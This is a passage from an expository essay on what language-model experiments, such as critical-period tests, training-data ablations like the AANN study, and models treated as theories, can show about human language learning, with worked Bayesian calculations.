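- s is the probability that people and the network share the relevant mechanism, meaning whatever determines whether experience produces the effects.
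- b is the probability that a learner unrelated to people in this respect would show no effect.

If people and the network share the mechanism, the network will show no effect when I is true and will show one when I is false. If they don't share it, the network will show no effect with probability b, whether or not I is true. The overall probability of finding no effect is therefore s + (1 − s)b if I is true, and (1 − s)b if it is false. The network that shows no effect favours I by the ratio of the two:

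(s + (1 − s)b) / ((1 − s)b)

Suppose the researcher starts with a probability of 0.5 for I, and sets both s and b at 0.5. The ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3. Her odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a probability of 0.75. Other values give these results:

| Probability of a shared mechanism (s) | Probability of I if b = 0.5 | Probability of I if b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
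| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

At s = 0, the network would leave her opinion unchanged, and at s = 1 it would make her certain. The Copernican assumption implies starting with a fairly high s, but it doesn't specify how high, and her conclusion depends heavily on the value. It also depends on the probability she first gave I. If that had been only 0.2, setting s and b to 0.5 would raise it to 0.43, and she would still think experience the more likely cause. A reasonable first guess for b is 0.5, because small networks in the 1980s and 1990s showed entrenchment and GPT-2 and RoBERTa did not.

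The calculation also assumes that the experiment would have revealed any effect the network was prone to. But the learning rate went back up when the second language began, which could have hidden an effect. Suppose there was a 30% chance that it would. Someone who set s at 0.9 and b at 0.5 would then reach 0.74 instead of 0.95, so even high confidence that people and networks learn alike doesn't make up for doubt about whether the test worked.

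Physicists have a similar problem with black holes. According to theory, black holes give off Hawking radiation, but it is far too faint to detect. Some physicists therefore study "dumb holes", regions of a fluid that flow inward faster than sound, so that sound cannot escape. The equations for the two match. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) found that radiation from a dumb hole makes radiation from black holes more probable only if some uncertain assumption supports both predictions. Here, the assumption is that physics at extremely high frequencies barely affects the radiation. Even though the equations match, without such a link the experiment leaves the probability for black holes unchanged, as a network does when s is zero.

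*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) objects that such reasoning begs the question. Experiments on fluids can confirm that anything the theory correctly describes will radiate, but not that the theory correctly describes real black holes. Similarly, experiments on GPT-2 can show what happens to a learner that works like GPT-2, but only evidence about children can show whether they work that way. Children are easier to study than black holes, and researchers can get evidence about s by comparing the mistakes that children and networks make while learning. But they can't stop a child's brain from maturing to see what experience alone would do.

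### Why ten transformers don't count ten times

Another way to make the inference is to treat learners as draws from a bag. Let p be the proportion of possible learners in which experience alone produces no critical period effects, and suppose that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely to begin with. Drawing a network without the effects makes high values of p more likely, and the probability density goes from 1 to 2p. The chance that the next learner will be the same is the average value of p under the new density:

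∫ p × 2p dp = 2/3

If people are the next draw, one network has raised the probability of I from 1/2 to 2/3. Laplace's rule of succession gives the general formula, in which the probability that the next result will be the same after k such results in n draws is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Ten such results in ten draws would give 11/12, or about 0.92.

But ten similar transformers do not justify 0.92, because the formula requires independent draws from the whole bag. Someone who has watched nine versions of GPT-2 learn a second language without difficulty can predict what the tenth will do, even if she knows nothing about learners in general. If all ten behave alike because they have the same design, they count as one draw, and the probability stays at 2/3. Extra runs of GPT-2 from different random weights mainly guard against a fluke. RoBERTa adds somewhat more because it has a different training task,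 but it is still a transformer trained on the same text. HuBERT is a better addition because it learns from recordings, though it also uses a transformer.

Even very different learners would only take the argument so far. Dardashti and colleagues also worked out what happens as physicists test more and more kinds of dumb hole. The probability for black holes keeps rising, but by no more than

(1 − x)(m₁ − m₀)

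Here x is the initial probability of the linking assumption, m₁ is the probability of the prediction for black holes if that assumption is true, and m₀ is its probability if the assumption is false. For language, the linking assumption might be that experience leaves successful learners in general free of critical period effects. Suppose this assumption has an initial probability of 0.5, and that I has a probability of 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. The probability of I then starts at 0.6, and artificial learners can raise it by at most 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, however many are tested. The limit is 0.8 because people might still be an exception to a rule that holds for learners in general. With the values Dardashti and colleagues tried, three or four successful experiments could be enough to get close to the limit.

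They also prove that, if the linking assumption is initially more likely than not, physicists learn more from an experiment when they were less sure beforehand that their model of the fluid was right. By the same logic, an unfamiliar kind of language learner would be more informative than another transformer. Constantinescu and colleagues ask for replications in other artificial learners, including more humanlike ones.

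### Typical of which class?

In 1996, Gott applied his rule to the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they won. Caves points out that if all thirty clubs had the same chance each year, the figure would have been 1 − (29/30)⁹, or 26%. Both calculations assume nothing is special about the White Sox, but Gott's treats 1996 as a random moment in a losing streak, while the other treats the team as one of thirty equally likely winners.

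This is the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of cases from which an example is treated as a typical draw, and a probability can change with the choice of class. The problem is usually raised against people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects other accounts, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Updating with s and b doesn't avoid the problem either, because a researcher's choice of s depends on which learners she groups people with.

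Results from modern transformers suggest that experience does not cause critical period effects, while results from the small networks of the 1980s and 1990s suggest that it does. Someone could argue that people belong with the older networks, because a neuron's output levels off as it nears its maximum firing rate, much as the output of a unit in those networks does. People could also be grouped with other mammals, whose brains prune connections on a partly biological timetable. That might lead a biologist to agree with Constantinescu and colleagues without considering transformers. The "theoretical class of language learners" includes all these and every learner that nobody has built, and there is no agreed way to say how common each kind is.

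*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when people make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer can group drivers by age, town or car and see which grouping best predicts their claims. But there is only one human species, and nobody can observe what experience would do to it without maturation.

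### Learners that engineers selected

The language models that researchers study are not drawn at random from any class. Chemla and Nefdt (2024) argue in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* that these models have been optimised both by training and by a process like natural selection, in which laboratories try many designs, compare them on benchmarks, and develop the most successful ones further. They roughly estimate that laboratories have tested millions of models over a few decades. The survivors, such as BERT and GPT-4, are "not default or random samples of a diverse population".

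Selecting model designs by their benchmark scores can influence what the models learn, even if they never train on the benchmark. Suppose engineers discard every design that does badly on BLiMP. The designs that remain will tend to have biases that suit English grammar. Chemla and Nefdt compare this to publication bias in psychology, where the published experiments are the ones that worked. So when a model selected this way learns grammar, a nativist can argue that its designers gave it helpful biases, perhaps without meaning to.

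Chemla and Nefdt also say that a fair test would require researchers first to define a specific bias for language, and then to agree on how to sample learners at random from those without one. The researchers would also have to show that these learners acquire language as people do, from the same input. Chemla and Nefdt know of nobody who has tried. Even if the Copernican assumption allows learners with a bias for language, it still requires some reason to regard GPT-2 as ordinary, and the fact that GPT-2 came out of an engineering competition isn't such a reason.

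They are less convincing against the claim that transformers are general-purpose learners. They point out that a large network could contain separate parts for separate tasks and a mechanism for sending each input to the right one, so its success at several tasks would not show that it handles them all in the same way. But separate transformer networks work well on images and protein structures, which is decent evidence that the design isn't suited only to language.

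For critical periods, selection matters for a more specific reason that Chemla and Nefdt don't discuss. Engineers want networks that can still learn after long training, because they often train a model once, at great expense, and then adapt it to many tasks. RoBERTa's designers compared it with its rivals on GLUE after this kind of extra training. A design that became fixed during its first round of training would have done badly and might never have become popular. GPT-2 and RoBERTa may therefore lack a critical period partly because engineers had a use for networks without one, which is a reason to raise b. With s at 0.5, raising b from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the probability of I from 0.75 to 0.68.

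On the other hand, nobody chose these designs for their resemblance to Finnish emigrants, so their behaviour with two languages is less suspect than their scores on a famous benchmark. Evolution also shaped people, and two processes that both favour efficient language learning might produce similar solutions, much as squid and vertebrates both evolved eyes with lenses. But Chemla and Nefdt expect some features of human language to be accidents of evolutionary history. If a critical period is one of them, engineers would have no reason to reproduce it.

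### What known differences do to the default

Step 3 of the argument doesn't apply where there is reason to think otherwise, and people and networks differ in many known ways. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) focuses on what each starts with. On this account, evolution gives a child expectations about what any language can be like, broad enough to allow for every language but narrow enough to make one learnable. Standard language models start without such expectations and have to infer everything from text. The largest train on tens of trillions of words and word pieces, about a million times what a child gets. Chemla and Nefdt would reply that no learner starts without biases and that years of selection have given models some useful ones. Even if they are right, a child and a network start with different biases.

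Training can change that difference. *Learning to Learn a Language* also reports training a transformer only on artificial sequences, with each "language" generated by its own randomly drawn model of causes and effects. The network could still learn to predict natural text from examples in its context. Repeating the critical-period experiment with a network like this would test whether GPT-2 had no difficulty with a late second language because it lacked prior expectations.

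Not every difference should lower s. To a physicist studying resonance, a weight on a string and an electrical circuit are the same kind of system, because the same equations describe both. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* uses this example to show that whether two systems are the same kind depends on what one wants to know about them. The fact that a brain is made of cells doesn't by itself affect s, but how those cells adjust their connections probably does, because that could determine whether early learning makes later learning harder. The amount of spare capacity could matter for the same reason.

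Several modest doubts together can lower s substantially. Suppose a researcher sets s at 0.9 and then thinks of three differences, each with an independent 30% chance of altering the relevant mechanism. Her s falls to 0.9 × 0.7³, or about 0.31. If b is 0.5 and she starts with even odds on I, a network without the effects raises her probability for I to 0.65, instead of the 0.95 she would have reached with s at 0.9.

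Constantinescu and colleagues could accept all of this. They offer the assumption only for a researcher who has no other evidence or reasoning, and they acknowledge that people and models differ in many ways that might matter. Their best reply to critics is that the assumption is a starting point, which evidence should displace. Gott defends his own rule in the same way. In May 1993, when Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The record of earlier presidents narrowed that to between 72 and 4,295. Adding the constitutional limit on terms and the chances of re-election, death and resignation narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. He left after 2,795 more days, which was within all three ranges, but nobody who had the third estimate would have used the first.

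The reply is weaker as a defence of the demand that critics name the difference responsible. If similar drugs have failed before, a doctor can reasonably doubt that a drug that cured mice will cure people, even without knowing what will go wrong. A psychologist can likewise give s a low value because networks have already turned out to forget a first language in a way adults don't. It is also unclear who should bear the burden of proof, since Plantinga and colleagues put it on the critics' opponents.

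The demand is more useful for choosing experiments. A critic who thinks GPT-2 avoided entrenchment because it had spare capacity can train smaller and smaller networks on Finnish until they have little spare capacity left, then test whether they learn English poorly.

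## Language models as proofs of what can be learned

The Copernican assumption is that people and networks learn alike. Warstadt and Bowman's case for ablation doesn't depend on this. It only requires that the network be no better placed to learn than a child. If the network can then learn without a particular advantage, so can the child.

They trace the idea back to the Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II, who in the thirteenth century kept children from hearing any language to find out whether they would speak Hebrew, Latin, Greek or their mothers' tongue. An ablation similarly deprives a network of something, without harming anyone and usually on a smaller scale.

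### Removing one advantage at a time

Warstadt and Bowman use the term "learning scenario" for a learner, with its innate biases, and the environment it learns from. An ablation concerns a target, T, a specific piece of linguistic knowledge, and an advantage, A, anything in the learner or the environment that makes acquiring T more likely.

Their example is the sentence "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", whose last clause sits inside three others. T is the ability to recognise that "live" would be wrong at the end. A is direct exposure to triply embedded clauses like this one. The experimenter also needs a hypothesis about children. Here it is that they have grounding, meaning that they can connect words to things they perceive and do, and that they have no innate preference for rules based on phrase structure. The experiment then goes like this:

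1. Delete every sentence with a triply embedded clause from the training text.
2. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.
3. Test whether it gives "where the girl lives" a higher probability than "where the girl live" at the end of such sentences.
4. Compare the network's remaining advantages with the child's.

If the network passes and also lacks a built-in preference for phrase structure, then the hypothetical child doesn't need A. This holds even though the network has never seen a girl, because a child who can see has one more source of help.

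If the network fails, the missing sentences may be the reason, but so may the missing grounding. A child who can see whether the speaker means one girl or several might learn verb endings faster. Unless the network had everything else that helps a child, its failure doesn't show that children need A.

Unintended flaws in an experiment have the same effect. Warstadt and Bowman imagine testing whether learners need 50 examples of an irregular plural to learn that it is plural, using text that happens to be full of agreement errors. If a network succeeds on fewer than 50 examples despite the errors, the evidence that learners don't need 50 is stronger, but a network that fails might have succeeded on cleaner text.

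### Why success carries over more easily than failure

Real networks are better off than children in some ways and worse off in others. Warstadt and Bowman list the main differences:

| | Advantages of humans | Advantages of typical language models |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Sight, touch and movement; interaction with other people; interaction with their surroundings; intonation and rhythm | Much more text; edited writing; punctuation |
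| Innate | More adjustable connections; general learning biases; possibly biases specific to language | Numerical precision; larger working memory |

Neither column contains everything in the other, so a model's success or failure doesn't automatically carry over to children. But researchers can easily remove most of the model's environmental advantages by cutting the amount of text, stripping out punctuation or replacing encyclopedia articles with transcribed speech. Nobody can yet give a network everything a child experiences. The more practical test is therefore to make a network worse off than a child and hope it succeeds, rather than to make it better off and see whether it fails.

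The value of each result can be put in numbers. Let N be the claim that people need A to learn T, and suppose a researcher gives it a probability of 0.5. She thinks there is an 80% chance that her network has no relevant advantage over people. If N is true and the network has no such advantage, it can't pass. Otherwise, suppose it passes half the time. It then passes with probability 0.5 if N is false and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if N is true. A pass lowers N to

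0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

and a failure raises it to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64

With a weaker network, which passes a fifth of the time in cases where the stronger one passed half the time, a pass still lowers N to 0.17, but a failure raises it only to 0.55. Weakening the network therefore makes a pass less likely but no less informative, while a failure becomes very weak evidence.

An experiment on function words, such as "the", "at" and "is", shows why it is hard to draw conclusions about children from a model's failures. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained GPT-2 on several altered versions of Wikipedia. The networks did best at grammar when the function words were left unchanged and worst when the researchers removed them all. But function words usually mark the edges of phrases, and in speech intonation helps to do this too,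 so a child might cope better without function words than GPT-2 did. Better evidence that people rely on them comes from experiments in which people learned invented languages more easily when frequent words marked the phrases.

Ziv and colleagues tested eight models on sentences in which one gap is acceptable only because of another. English allows "Which car did the attempt to repair damage?", where "repair" and "damage" both lack an object, but not "Which car did the attempt to repair damage the garage?" The models did not master such patterns. From this failure, Ziv and colleagues infer that a learner without innate grammar would not acquire them from a realistic amount of text. On Warstadt and Bowman's view, applying this conclusion to children requires assuming that sight, conversation and intonation would not have helped. That assumption is plausible, since it is hard to see what a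 child could look at that would reveal so abstract a pattern, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

A failure may also be specific to one network. Linzen and Baroni describe two LSTMs, similar in design and training text, that were tested on "I know who the painting by fetched a high price" and its acceptable counterpart, "I know who the family bought the painting by last year". One network accepted both kinds of sentence and the other rejected both. One success would show that such networks can learn the difference, but to show that they can't, researchers would have to rule out every reasonable variant.

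### A construction deleted from the training text

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They call the construction AANN, after its order of article, adjective, numeral and noun. It appeared 2,448 times in their 100-million-word training text, or in about 0.02% of utterances. For a full ablation, they deleted every instance they could find, repeated other sentences to keep the amount of text the same, and trained new transformers.

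The test used 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. To pass an item, a network had to prefer the correct phrase to four corrupted ones, which in this case would be:

- a five beautiful days
- beautiful five days
- a five days
- a beautiful days

Networks trained on the full text passed about 70% of the time, and networks trained without AANNs passed 47%. A model that ranked the five phrases at random would pass 20% of the time, because all four comparisons involve the same correct phrase. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, or one half to the fourth power, which treats the comparisons as independent. The 47% result is far above both figures, and models that only count sequences of two or four words scored zero.

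Their search might have missed some AANNs, so they tested whether that mattered by replacing 300 AANNs with scrambled phrases and leaving the others in the text. The networks did hardly any better on the scrambled order, so a few hundred overlooked examples probably don't explain the 47%. They also replaced all the AANNs with phrases in the order "five beautiful a days". The resulting network scored 37% on that order and about 43% on the real one, though it had never seen the real one.

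The researchers then looked for the source of this knowledge by deleting related constructions as well. Phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "Six months is a long time" both treat a plural as a single unit. Deleting them made unseen AANNs less probable, by 36.5% on average, a bigger drop than deleting a larger number of random sentences caused. The researchers also tested phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine", which have nearly the same word order as AANNs, but deleting those made almost no difference.

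How far this carries over to people depends on step 4. The networks' hundred million words were a generous but not unreasonable amount, at the top of Warstadt and Bowman's estimate of what a child hears by puberty. But the networks went through the text up to 20 times, which no child does. They also learned a good deal about the construction without direct exposure, but exposure clearly helped. The experiment supports the claim that people could acquire partial knowledge of AANNs from related phrases, though it doesn't show that they could acquire all of it that way.

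### Finding the indirect evidence

*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) distinguishes direct evidence, in which the learner hears the construction itself, from indirect evidence, which the learner must use to infer what is grammatical. That year, Abhinav Patil and colleagues also extended the ablation to fifteen grammatical phenomena, using a method they called filtered corpus training. For each phenomenon, they removed the direct evidence from a body of Wikipedia text and trained new networks on the rest. Accuracy generally fell only modestly, so the networks must have been learning from something else.

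Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, set out to identify it. They trained five transformers on the same Wikipedia text and calculated how much each of its 2.4 million sentences contributed to each grammatical preference. The calculation compares two lists of numbers. One, q, gives the direction in which each weight should change to improve the network's choices on minimal pairs. The other, g, gives the direction in which learning from a particular sentence pushes the weights. Leaving out a correction for how the weights interact, the score is

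q·g / |g|

As an invented example, suppose a model has only two weights and q is (1, 2). A sentence with g of (0.5, 1) pushes in exactly the same direction as q and scores 2.24. A sentence with g of (4, −1) pushes much harder, but mostly in the wrong direction, and scores 0.49.

For each phenomenon, the researchers set aside the direct evidence, deleted the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained and retrained the networks. In all fifteen cases, accuracy fell by more than it did when they deleted 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Deleting the sentences that supported a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so each set of sentences helped mainly with its own phenomenon.

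Many of them shared part of the structure in question. One pair tests whether a network prefers "themselves" to "itself" in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One of the most useful sentences for this was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a matching pronoun but no clause inside its subject. A learner could combine what it gets from this sentence with what it has learned about such clauses elsewhere.

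Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed. In some cases, the networks also had little knowledge to remove. On pairs that test words like "ever" in questions, they were right only 31% of the time even when trained on the full text. A high score could also depend heavily on one kind of evidence. The networks scored 82% on sentences with "only", but deleting the indirect evidence lowered their score by 42 points more than deleting random sentences did.

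Other studies have found limits. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* found weak generalisation, according to Dai and colleagues. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain, 2025) tested models trained on up to 100 million words. The best one gave the missing noun in phrases like "day upon day" an average probability of 81%, even when the phrase being tested had never appeared in its training text. But it could barely tell figurative uses of idioms from literal ones. Related phrases don't reveal an idiom's conventional meaning, so people and networks probably both need direct exposure to learn it.

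### When an advantage gets in the way

The triply embedded example assumes that grounding can only help. If grounding could also hinder learning, a network might succeed because it had none, and its success would not show that a child could do the same. The "less is more" hypothesis raises a similar worry. If it is right, the large working memory in the table is actually a handicap for the model.

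Warstadt and Bowman's definition deals with part of this. They define an advantage as anything that makes acquiring T more likely, so a feature that makes it less likely isn't one, and a small memory that helps is a human advantage. They also reject the idea that being able to represent more grammars is always better. A learner that considers only a few kinds of grammar will do better if the right one is among them, and nativists think children have this advantage.

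But we can't tell from the definition which features help, and the answer may depend on what is being learned. Yang and colleagues, in their study of the poverty of the stimulus, tried three biases meant to make models learn more like people. The biases improved grammar in general but did not consistently help with the disputed constructions, and different biases helped with different constructions. More input can also do harm. The critical-period networks that learned two languages together ended up slightly worse at English than those that learned only English.

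Researchers therefore need to defend the premise for each experiment. It seems safe for the "five days" networks, because being able to look at a calendar probably wouldn't stop a child from generalising from "a few days". It is much less safe for a network that differs from a child mainly in remembering every word of a long passage.

### Learnable traits may still be innate

Even a perfect ablation would not show whether people learn T, since evolution may have built in something that people could also have learned from experience. A nativist could accept every result about AANNs and still hold that children are born expecting certain kinds of phrase. Misra and Mahowald point out that their findings fit more than one theory. The networks may have linked separate constructions that resemble each other, or they may have learned an underlying structure from which linguists would derive both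 the common and the rare constructions.

Warstadt and Bowman reply that the ablation tests a common nativist argument, that a bias must be innate because children couldn't learn the grammar without it. If a suitably deprived network learns the grammar, nativists need another reason to think the bias is innate. They might, for example, look at when children acquire the construction. Children who hear more phrases like "a few days" should tend to accept AANNs earlier if they learn AANNs from such phrases, but the amount should matter less if they are born with the relevant knowledge. Only data from children could decide between these explanations.

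### Networks with biases of their own

A different objection is that the networks may have had innate help all along. Baroni (2022), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, argues that modern networks are far too structured to serve as blank slates. He describes an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni in which networks learned from only four examples:

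- aabaa → b
- bbabb → a
- aaaaa → a
- bbbbb → b

The answer could be the middle letter or the third letter, which are the same in a string of five. The researchers tested the networks on longer strings such as "aaabaaa", where the middle letter is b and the third is a. Transformers and LSTMs with attention strongly preferred the middle letter, which Baroni treats as the hierarchical rule. LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring positions, strongly preferred the third. Since all the networks were trained on the same examples, the difference must have come from their designs.

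Warstadt and Bowman agree that every learner has biases. To show that people don't need a bias specific to language, they say, the network must lack such a bias, but it may have general ones as long as they are no stronger than a human's. They define a learner's innate advantage as the total probability that it reaches an acceptable grammar:

A(L, H\*) = Σ P(e), over all environments e in which L(e) is in H\*

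Here P(e) is the probability of environment e, L(e) is the grammar that learner L acquires in e, and H\* is the set of grammars a typical native speaker might have.

Comparing these totals isn't enough, however. Suppose there are three possible environments, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A child would learn the grammar in the first two, and a network in the first and last. The child has the greater advantage, 0.8 against 0.7, but if the ablation creates the last environment, the network will succeed where the child would fail. Warstadt and Bowman accept that the child must do at least as well as the network in the ablated environment in particular. They also concede that researchers would have much less need for networks if they could measure this in people.

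In practice they rely on indirect evidence. Transformers learn many kinds of data besides language, and in earlier experiments, transformers without prior language training did not settle on the phrase-structure rule for forming questions. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's result seems to conflict with this evidence, but picking the middle letter of a string is only loosely similar to finding the main clause of a sentence. A bias that matters for one target may be irrelevant to another, so the network's biases need checking against the particular T.

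Baroni also complains that researchers choose networks because engineers like them. At a 2018 workshop on analysing networks, 12 of the 13 relevant papers studied LSTMs. By 2020 all 9 studied transformers, and none gave a linguistic reason for the choice. Choosing a network this way is a serious fault in a theory of how people learn. It matters less in a proof of what can be learned, which can use any learner that has no unfair advantage. But Chemla and Nefdt argue that engineers may have favoured designs whose biases happen to suit language. If so, a network's success would be weaker evidence about children.

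### One result, two readings

Alex Warstadt is an author of both the ablation argument and the paper that introduced the Copernican assumption. Constantinescu and colleagues apply both kinds of reasoning to the finding that networks learned English no worse when they started it after German or Finnish. This finding is a counterexample to the claim that every successful learner must show critical period effects, whether or not people resemble the networks.

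The two approaches differ over whether experience alone produces the effects in people. The networks had experience without biological maturation, and they did not develop the effects. By the logic of ablation, this failure applies to people only if the networks had everything that might make early learning block later learning in a person. They may well have lacked something, such as neurons whose output levels off, so by this logic the failure gives little reason to think that experience isn't the cause in people. Under the Copernican assumption, the failure is evidence against that cause unless someone gives a reason to set the networks aside. A researcher who sees an even chance that people and networks share the mechanism could go from 50% to 75% confidence that experience alone is not enough.

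If the late starters had struggled with English, the two approaches would have led to more similar conclusions. The ablation argument would have shown that experience can produce the effects without maturation, and the Copernican assumption would have supported the further conclusion that it probably does so in people.

The same experiment also shows that networks can learn English as well after another language as alongside it. Adults tend to fall short of this, so either the networks had an advantage that adults lack, or something hinders adults. This conclusion doesn't assume that people and networks learn alike, but it leaves open whether the difference comes from a biological constraint on adults, the networks' spare capacity or the learning rate, which the researchers raised again when English training began.

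## The case for language models as model systems of human language

An ablation can show that a learner without innate grammar can learn a construction, but not how people learn it. Some researchers think language models can help explain this too. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi makes the strongest claim, that a trained model is a theory of language and a better one than linguists in Chomsky's tradition have produced. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald make the more modest claim that scientists can learn about human language by studying models alongside people.

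### A trained network as a theory

Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, starts with gravity. Imagine a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance or to the square of distance. She can write one equation that covers both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α · 1/r + (1 − α) · 1/r²

At a distance of 2, the force is 0.5 if α is 1 and 0.25 if α is 0. If she measures 0.26, the best value of α is 0.04, which favours the inverse-square law. She has chosen between two theories by fitting one number. Piantadosi argues that training a language model chooses among a huge range of possible theories in the same way, by fitting billions of numbers, although it is hard to read the chosen theory off the weights.

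Piantadosi then compares the result with generative grammar, the tradition Chomsky founded, which explains languages through formal rules and innate constraints. A version of GPT-2 scored nearly 90% on SyntaxGym, a collection of tests of English constructions. As far as he knew, nobody had tested a generative grammar on it. The model's engineers also hadn't built in any of the innate principles that generative linguists considered necessary.

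The gravity example shows that fitting can select a theory, but the data determine what the theory describes. The physicist fits her equation to forces, whereas training fits a network to text, and people might produce similar text in a different way from the network. Two critics therefore accused Piantadosi of a fallacy, like concluding that a wet person has been swimming when they may only have been caught in the rain. He replies that scientists rarely deduce theories from data, and that successful predictions still make a theory more probable. That is true, but how much more probable depends on how likely a differently built system would be to make the same predictions.

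Katzir rejects Piantadosi's claim outright in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*. Futrell (2026) does too, in his lecture *What can language models tell us about language?*, where he says that linguistic theory still provides the best formal description of what speakers know.

### Models alongside linguistic theory

In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe language models as "model systems and working proofs of concept" for gradient, usage-based accounts of language. These accounts hold that grammar emerges from patterns in how people use language, and that its categories are matters of degree. For example, the meaning of "green tea" is less predictable from its words than that of "green car", but more predictable than that of "green thumb". A network can represent all three without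 sorting phrases into those people work out from the words and those they memorise. Linguists had long held such views, but had struggled to build a system based on them that could produce sentences.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries, which Futrell and Mahowald answered in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). They want to keep concepts such as "grammatical subject" even if no single part of a brain or network corresponds to each one. They compare these concepts to beliefs, such as the belief that the moon is not made of cheese. People hold that belief even if they have never thought about it, and we predict their behaviour better by crediting them with such beliefs.

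### Predictions that failed

In 1957, Chomsky argued that any statistical model would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" as equally remote from English, because neither had ever occurred. Futrell tested GPT-2 on a new pair of the same kind. The model assigned "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and assigned the same words in reverse about 2⁻⁹³, so the grammatical order was eight times more probable.

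Probability still differs from grammaticality. GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability 64 times higher than "The ancient crustaceans expired", which contains rarer words. Researchers therefore rely on minimal pairs.

Scepticism about statistical learning lasted well into this century. According to Futrell and Mahowald, a 2015 review repeated the claim that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without built-in structure. Even researchers who favoured statistical learning doubted that neural networks would scale up. In 2011, one of the best networks produced incoherent phrases such as "consistent street forests". Later networks learned more from text than the sceptics had thought possible, though they usually needed far more language than a child hears.

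### Agreement, gaps and a plural switch

The strongest evidence comes from controlled tests. In "The key to the old cabinets is", the subject is singular but the nearest noun is plural. When the subject was singular, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability in 79% of cases, while people get 85% right on this task. When the subject was plural, GPT-2 was always right, but this is weaker evidence for sentences like "The keys to the old cabinets are", where matching the verb to the nearest noun also gives the correct answer.

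Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on simplified English in which the subject always stood next to its verb. The networks preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" over "The key to the cabinets are on the table", although agreement with the nearest noun would have fitted their training equally well. Some earlier networks had learned to form questions using a rule based on word order. Futrell and Mahowald point out that Ahuja and colleagues' networks learned the phrase-structure rule from the same data when given a more realistic training task. The task can't be the whole explanation, because Yedetore and colleagues' networks learned to predict ordinary speech and still relied on word order.

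Other tests concern filler–gap dependencies. In "I know what the librarian placed on the wrong shelf", "what" is the filler, and there is a gap after "placed" where its object would normally go. English does not allow "I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed there". Linguists call a phrase that blocks the dependency an island. Futrell, with Wilcox and Levy, tested six kinds of island and concluded that networks can learn a good deal about them, though with some failures, even from a childhood's worth of text.

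Lan, Chemla and Katzir found further failures on sentences where one gap is acceptable only because of another. Futrell replies that many theories treat those sentences as a separate problem, and that psychologists who saw the same pattern in reading times would count it as evidence of learning. His first point is fair, but the second sets a weaker standard, because a model's probabilities can shift in the direction a rule predicts and still be higher for the ungrammatical sentence.

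Researchers can also alter a network while it runs. Brinkmann and colleagues found a direction in a network's internal numbers that corresponds to "plural" in English subjects. Adding this direction to the numbers for a singular subject changed the form of the verb, and the same direction also changed verbs in other languages. This is better evidence than a test score that language models can serve as model systems, because it shows something about how the verb form is determined inside the network.

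### What happened in vision

Futrell and Mahowald expect networks to resemble brains mainly because of research on vision. In 1959, Hubel and Wiesel reported that neurons early in the visual system respond to edges. In 1996, Olshausen and Field showed that a network develops similar edge detectors if it has to represent images accurately with only a few units active at a time. AlexNet, built in 2012 to classify photographs, developed them too. Yamins and colleagues then found that the later layers of such networks resembled later stages of visual processing in primates. The networks helped explain that brains detect edges because doing so is an efficient way to represent a world of objects.

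Cao and Yamins explain the resemblance by arguing that the harder a problem is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, which they call the Contravariance Principle. There are dozens of ways to sort a list of numbers, but fewer designs work for a visual system, which has to be fast, reliable and able to recognise a cup in any light. If a problem has 1,000 possible solutions and each requirement rules out nine-tenths of those that remain, three requirements leave only one. Futrell and Mahowald think language is hard in the same way.

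Unlike the Copernican assumption, this principle gives a reason to expect language models to resemble people. It requires only that GPT-2 and people have solved the same hard problem, not that GPT-2 is a typical learner. But the principle applies to the solutions learners reach, not to how they reach them. Futrell and Mahowald cite the experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues as one sign that people and models learn differently. A network could therefore represent plurals much as an English speaker does and still be a poor guide to why a Finnish emigrant finds English hard.

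The comparison is also harder to check for language than for vision. Neuroscientists could study vision by recording from the brains of cats and monkeys, but no nonhuman animal has human language. The internal states of language models do help predict activity in the brain's language areas, though Futrell and Mahowald admit that the evidence is less clear than in vision.

### Preferences instead of prohibitions

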